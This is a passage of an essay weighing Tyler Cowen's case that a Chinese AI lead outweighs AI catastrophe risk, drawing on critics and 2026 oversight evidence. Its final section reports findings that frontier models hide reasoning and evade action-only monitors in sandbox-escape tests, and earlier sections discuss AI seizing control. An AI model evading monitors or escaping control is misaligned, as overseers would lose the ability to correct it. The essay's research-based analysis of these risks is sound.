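
### The danger of an American lead

A month after the interview, Cowen also warned of a danger on the American side, nationalizing AI. According to TBPN Digest, he argued in his column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" that private companies had built the strongest models and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. The column appeared in The Free Press on 15 March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over the government's use of Anthropic's model, Claude.

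But in the ending, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race*, he writes that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, which could become "the bad guy itself." He says the United States is not always a force for good, citing the Vietnam War, and might behave worse if nothing constrained it. He therefore wants to combine faster technological progress and careful military procurement with some of the anti-war suspicion of the 1960s and 1970s. He admits that these ideas are not entirely consistent.

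The worry about what America would do with a lead is consistent with the claim that it would do very little, if the victims are weak countries. In February, Cowen doubted that the United States could do much to a nuclear-armed China, but he allowed that an AI advantage might let it do more in places like Venezuela. America also fought a much weaker opponent in Vietnam.

The column changes the comparison in premise (4). If lack of constraint makes a government dangerous, then a strong rival helps keep the United States in check, and a very large American lead has its own risks. Cowen could answer that courts, elections and a free press restrain the American government, and that China's leaders face much weaker checks. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one of the same size, but a weaker reason to want the American lead to be as large as possible.

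### Whether China is running the same race

Some critics think Cowen and Washington misunderstand China's goals. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan said the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". American laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly any mental work a person can, while Beijing mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. R. David Edelman of MIT, who spoke with him, thought power would come from this kind of adoption, but he also said the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in China than in the United States.

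Official documents support Chan. Transformer found no reference to AGI in AI+, the government's main plan for the technology, and only a cautious phrase about exploring paths toward AGI in the five-year plan released in March 2026. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's compute into one national project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. American companies have had reasons to suggest that China is making such an effort. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

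The laboratories may be more ambitious than the state. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed himself to building AGI, and Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take the goal more seriously than most observers believe. China could also do harm with AI without wanting AGI, since its military and security agencies have long sought to use AI. Chan's evidence makes a Chinese lead at the frontier seem less likely, but it is little help in judging how dangerous one would be.

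Robert Wright questioned the race in 2023, in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*. China had just published AI rules much stricter than anything under discussion in the West, and he thought a government so anxious about stability would be careful with the technology. He thought China was very unlikely to invade the United States or cripple its economy, and that it was much more plausible that reckless development would throw American society into chaos while China stayed stable. That made "Because China" an argument for caution. Chinese laboratories have since come within months of the frontier, so strict rules did not keep them out of the competition. But Wright's list of ways the United States could lose is still useful, because Cowen has never offered such a list.

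Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) asks Amodei for the same kind of detail. Amodei had written that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks American companies were trying to prevent and, even if they avoided them, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he wants to know what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A better model does not produce drones without minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. This is a fair demand, though it is not very reassuring about drones, because China is strongest in manufacturing.

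Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency because he warns that AI may escape human control but then assumes that it would obey Beijing. That seems unfair, since Amodei covers both possibilities. The two dangers he describes match the two meanings of Cowen's "more Chinese", and he states them more clearly than Cowen did.

### The case for worrying anyway

James Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, defends the concern by asking readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful large language model like the one behind ChatGPT in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. He expects readers to find this alarming, and most Americans probably would. But in reality an American company got there first, and China spent the following years catching up without losing territory or its political independence.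 To show that the United States or its allies would fare worse, Pethokoukis would need to say what Beijing would do with its lead.

Prasad and Welch distinguish a race with a finish line, like the one to the moon, from an indefinite race in which the competitors' positions matter the whole time. Their example of the second kind is the contest between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War, which neither side could win for good. They think AI is also the second kind, so they can accept Cowen's point that leads are temporary and still fear a Chinese one. They fear that if Xi Jinping were briefly level or ahead and did not expect it to last, he might move against Taiwan while he could. They also fear that transformative AI would give China a rapidly growing economic advantage, which is hard to reconcile with Cowen's estimate that AI will add half a percentage point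 a year to economic growth.

The Taiwan scenario is the best support for premise (4), because it needs only a short Chinese lead and a leader with something to gain from it. But a rapidly widening American lead could also tempt Xi to act early. Prasad and Welch cite Japan, whose leaders decided to attack the United States in 1941 because they expected their position to get worse. Bauschard points to a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI, if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that prominent Americans should stop talking about using AGI to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because such talk frightens people.

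## How the danger from AI itself enters the comparison

Cowen's argument depends mostly on his fifth premise, that the danger from AI itself is too uncertain to outweigh a Chinese lead.

### Why Cowen distrusts arguments about catastrophe

In his March 2023 essay, Cowen wrote that he was "a bit distressed" whenever he read of someone arguing himself into a serious fear of AI. He thought long arguments give people the illusion that they can predict the future, and he mocked the typical case as having nine parts and resting on eight concepts first discussed on LessWrong eleven years earlier. He wrote that at some point a person's "inner Hayekian" has to take over. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind can gather all the knowledge a society uses, so anyone who claims to foresee how a whole society will develop is probably fooling himself.

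The joke has a sound point about probability behind it, though Cowen did not spell it out. If an argument needs nine independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the whole argument has about a 13% chance of being right. People who have spent years on the steps may feel much surer than that. Even so, 13% would be a very high chance of extinction, and a catastrophe could also happen in a way the argument left out.

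### Whether uncertainty makes the danger small

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone straight from having no idea what will happen to concluding that it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he too thought survival more likely than not, but he objected to the inference. He tried three versions of it and said he had trouble finding a strong one.

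Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely threaten to kill everyone, so people should assume a low risk until they have strong evidence of a high one. Alexander argues that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would be alarmed even without a base rate for such an event. People can also choose whichever base rate suits them. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, but by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out every time.

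Perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. But the number of possibilities doesn't determine the risk, because they are neither equally likely nor equally specific. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists, long dead, or short of uranium. If someone lists a hundred such possibilities and the aliens kill us in only one, the risk seems to be 1%, but doubling the list would halve that figure without changing anything about the ship.

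Cowen may instead have been treating an unproven danger as no danger. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

Alexander's own rule of assigning a probability of 50% under total ignorance has the same defect as counting futures, because someone who knows nothing cannot give 50% each to extinction, stagnation and utopia. But Alexander is right that a very low figure needs its own argument, and Cowen's phrase "a distant possibility" could mean 10% or 0.01%. Doubt about the size of a risk also does not eliminate it. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is zero, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in ten, should act as if the risk were 1%.

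Zvi Mowshowitz answered Cowen's essay almost paragraph by paragraph. He agreed with much of it, including that the printing press and nearly every other invention had been good, and he considered the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable. But he thought that AI above some level of ability would be more than a tool. If a system could think better and faster than people, could be copied, and had a goal, he expected it to take control of the future by default, because control helps with almost any goal. He regarded this as a broad prediction that would hold even if the details changed. He suggested that someone could similarly have predicted that humans would use fire to dominate the Earth at the expense of what other animals value.

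Mowshowitz also used radical agnosticism against Cowen. If we know nothing about what a superhuman system will want, he argued, we should expect most possibilities to be bad for us, since few include keeping humans alive and well. Cowen assumes a good outcome unless a particular disaster happens, while Mowshowitz assumes a bad one unless particular things go right.

Both assumptions need support. Developers train models on human writing and test the results rather than choosing minds at random, so a survey of all possible minds is a poor guide to the ones companies will build. Cowen has since said that the smartest AIs are "made in our image." But those systems may still not stay under control as they improve, and Mowshowitz expected safety methods that work on current models to fail suddenly on much stronger ones. Engineers can investigate whether the methods will fail, and they don't need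 to forecast the next century to do it.

Mowshowitz was willing to suppose that Cowen might be right about China. He gave hypothetical figures, which he did not endorse, of a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds powerful AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. In that case, he wrote, Americans might have to go ahead "with heavy hearts", but they should still face the 50% risk and not treat it as undefined and therefore almost zero.

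### A weapon that nobody can control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen at a conference of Cowen's grant program, wrote in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023) that Cowen complained these replies ignored history and China. Aschenbrenner tried to address both. He asked readers to imagine 100 million of the world's smartest researchers working on a bioweapon. He argued that AI that could do this would be the most powerful weapon ever made, and that the United States must therefore beat China to it.

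But the United States must also be able to control superhuman AI, and Aschenbrenner thought that nobody had a convincing technical plan for doing so. If he was right, winning the race would give the United States a weapon that might cause harm without anyone deciding to use it. He recalled how close the world came to an accidental nuclear war early in the Cold War, for example when stray geese nearly triggered early warning systems.

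He modeled his remedy on the pandemic, when the best response was to develop vaccines as fast as possible, although people had argued about whether to lock down forever or let the virus spread. He proposed an alignment version of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated Covid vaccines. It would spend billions of dollars and recruit the best machine-learning researchers, and private donors could pay for it. Independent auditors, such as the group that later became METR, would test powerful new models. Laboratories would promise not to release a model capable of catastrophic damage until it had passed safety checks.

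He did not support the six-month pause. He expected companies to use it to prepare bigger training runs, and thought alignment research was in too poor a state to benefit much. Because America's lead was limited, he wanted to save any pause for a moment when the threat was clear and researchers could use it well.

Aschenbrenner also pointed out that Cowen had been agnostic about AI before and had been wrong. About a year earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who funded work on AI risk, had argued that human-level AI could come soon, and Cowen had replied that such forecasts made his head hurt. Many of the people who foresaw the rapid progress were building the systems and worrying about how to control them. Their record gives their worries some weight, although a model's abilities are easier to predict than its effects on the world. Aschenbrenner himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe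 at about 5% over 20 years.

Cowen can accept most of this, since he favors alignment research and supports export controls. He and Aschenbrenner would disagree about what to do if a model failed its checks while a Chinese rival was a few months behind. Aschenbrenner's rule would keep the model off the market until developers had fixed it, while Cowen's fifth premise suggests releasing it anyway.

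### Whether Cowen is equally agnostic about China

The claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be much worse than an American one is also a long-run forecast. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, that includes the effects of China having more of it. Cowen therefore can't set aside the danger from AI as unforeseeable without also discounting the danger from China.

The best reply is that people can judge states by their historical record. The Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and outsiders have seen how it treats dissent, Hong Kong and information about a new virus. Aschenbrenner adds that free countries barely defeated totalitarian ones twice in the last century. Superhuman AI has no comparable record. Cowen also allows that people can predict the short term, "albeit imperfectly", and China could move against Taiwan fairly soon.

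This works for the near future but less well over decades. In his interview on The Long Game, Cowen himself named the Taiping and Boxer rebellions, the rise of the Communists and the later market reforms as large events in China that few people had predicted. The record also comes from a world without transformative AI, and he expects AI to overturn that world. If short-term forecasts about China are acceptable, so are short-term forecasts about AI. An engineer can warn that a reactor design may melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society.

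### Weighing the two dangers

Suppose a slowdown lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *a* and raises the probability of a Chinese lead by *b*. Let *C* be how bad the catastrophe would be and *K* how bad the Chinese lead would be. Slowing down is better if

*aC* > *bK*, or equivalently *K*/*C* < *a*/*b*.

**Illustration, with invented figures.** If a slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 points, slowing is better unless a Chinese lead is more than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. Other figures give other thresholds:

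| Cut in chance of catastrophe | Rise in chance of a Chinese lead | Slowing is better if a Chinese lead is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 points | 1/10 as bad |
| 1 point | 50 points | 1/50 as bad |
| 0.1 point | 10 points | 1/100 as bad |
| 0.1 point | 50 points | 1/500 as bad |

If the catastrophe kills all eight billion people alive, a tenth of it is 800 million deaths. Hardly anyone thinks a Chinese lead would do that much harm, and Cowen called it "not quite existential". At 1/500 the threshold is 16 million deaths, and someone who fears that a Chinese lead would cause a great-power war might expect more harm than that. Counting future generations makes the catastrophe far worse and strengthens the case for slowing down.

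The result therefore depends heavily on how much risk a slowdown would remove. A cut of 1 percentage point is a fifth of Aschenbrenner's 5% and about a thirtieth of Alexander's 33%. If the whole risk were a tenth of a point, no slowdown could cut it by 1 point, and Cowen's argument would be much stronger. But he would have to argue for that low figure, which he cannot do from radical agnosticism.

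The Effective Altruism Forum post *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. This is persuasive for precautions with little downside, but the United States might lose its lead in a slowdown, so any reduction in the danger from AI has to be weighed against that risk.

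The illustration leaves out the benefits that a slowdown would delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people now alive can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, even with some risk that it kills them (quoted in Import AI, 2026). Roughly 60 million people die each year. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point saves, on average, 80 million people now alive, so if AI would otherwise prevent nearly all deaths, a delay of about 16 months would cancel the gain. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects AI to defeat aging quickly and counts only people alive today. It fits poorly with Cowen's forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. At that rate, a six-month delay would leave the economy about a quarter of one percent smaller.

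AI might also be less safe if China leads. Suppose a catastrophe is 5 percentage points more likely under a Chinese lead than under an American one. If a slowdown raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 points, it adds half a point of risk. This halves the slowdown's benefit and lowers the threshold from a tenth to a twentieth. If the difference were 10 points instead of 5, the slowdown would not reduce the risk at all. This is the most useful form of Cowen's worry about a "more Chinese" alignment problem, but only someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe can use it.

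### What Cowen has said since

By February 2026 Cowen sounded less agnostic about the danger from AI. When Jon Finer asked him about researchers who had resigned from AI companies over safety, he compared them to people quitting electricity companies in Edison's time because the companies had no plan to stop anyone from using electricity to kill. He said the theories that AI will kill everyone or put everyone out of work were not "close to being true". About losing control of AI, he said that "humans have never controlled the world, for better or worse." He worried more about whether Americans could rebuild their institutions, and about the politics of a crash in upper white-collar careers.

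This at least gives Alexander something like the estimate he asked for, but the two comparisons provide little evidence for it. Electricity can be misused, as AI can, but it doesn't make plans. And although no person or government has ever steered history, all the competing planners so far have been human, and people who fear losing control expect that to change.

Cowen complained in 2023 that pessimists about AI do not invest as if they expected disaster, and he developed the point in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024). The post describes a debate at a conference in Berkeley where several pessimists told him that the end would come as a complete surprise. He replied that if markets will not fall at all beforehand, then no earlier event will persuade more investors, so the pessimists are predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading. He took this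 as a sign that their argument is weak.

In August 2026 the science writer Tom Chivers objected that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it kills everyone, so betting against the market would be either foolish or pointless. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that people with this worry could keep their ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far out of the money. These options give the holder the right to sell at a price well below today's, so they are cheap and pay off only in a crash. He argued that most bad scenarios include frightening events along the way, when worriers could cash in. He took their not buying such options as a sign that deep down they did not expect things to be so bad.

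Others replied that by the time anyone noticed a takeover, AI would already control all infrastructure. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen called this absurd because the people saying it had already noticed. He also suggested that worriers neglect mundane harms, such as $100 billion in added cybersecurity costs, because the more dramatic fear of a takeover holds their group together.

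Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered that worriers do give investment advice, and that it is mostly bullish. They had told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia and take a job at Anthropic, and some recommend options that pay off if the stock market soars. They believe that AI will become transformative and might then kill everyone. The first belief matters far more to an investor, so investors who disagree with them think that AI is a bubble. Yglesias conceded that it was a little embarrassing for worriers to look so much like optimists.

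Yglesias has the stronger argument when it comes to people with moderate fears. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and a one-in-three chance that the market would crash first and leave time to spend the winnings. Those beliefs add only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash, which is a small reason to buy puts. Cowen's challenge is harder to answer for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely within a few years and will follow visible disasters. In both cases, the challenge tests whether people who fear AI act on their beliefs, which is weak evidence about whether those beliefs are true.

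Cowen was right that evidence should persuade more people if the danger is real, and more people have become worried. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The concern extends beyond the companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Experts can share a mistake, but their opinions make it harder to dismiss the fear as peculiar to LessWrong.

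### Evidence on alignment and oversight

The most useful evidence from 2026 is about whether developers can tell if their models are safe. In August, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that claim in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the danger from AI that automates research.

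Oversight is getting harder too. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a report for which AISI interviewed 25 experts, and stresses that safety increasingly depends on people being able to audit and monitor these systems. In December, AISI reported that frontier models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. When testers told them to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned in September that alignment was not keeping up with capabilities, according to Mowshowitz's *AI 185 Preference Cascade* (2026).

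None of this evidence gives a probability of catastrophe. The models in the sandbox tests were following instructions, so the tests measured whether they could escape, not whether they would try to unprompted. But if METR is right that the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, making them more capable removes that protection, and developers will need better alignment and monitoring to replace it.
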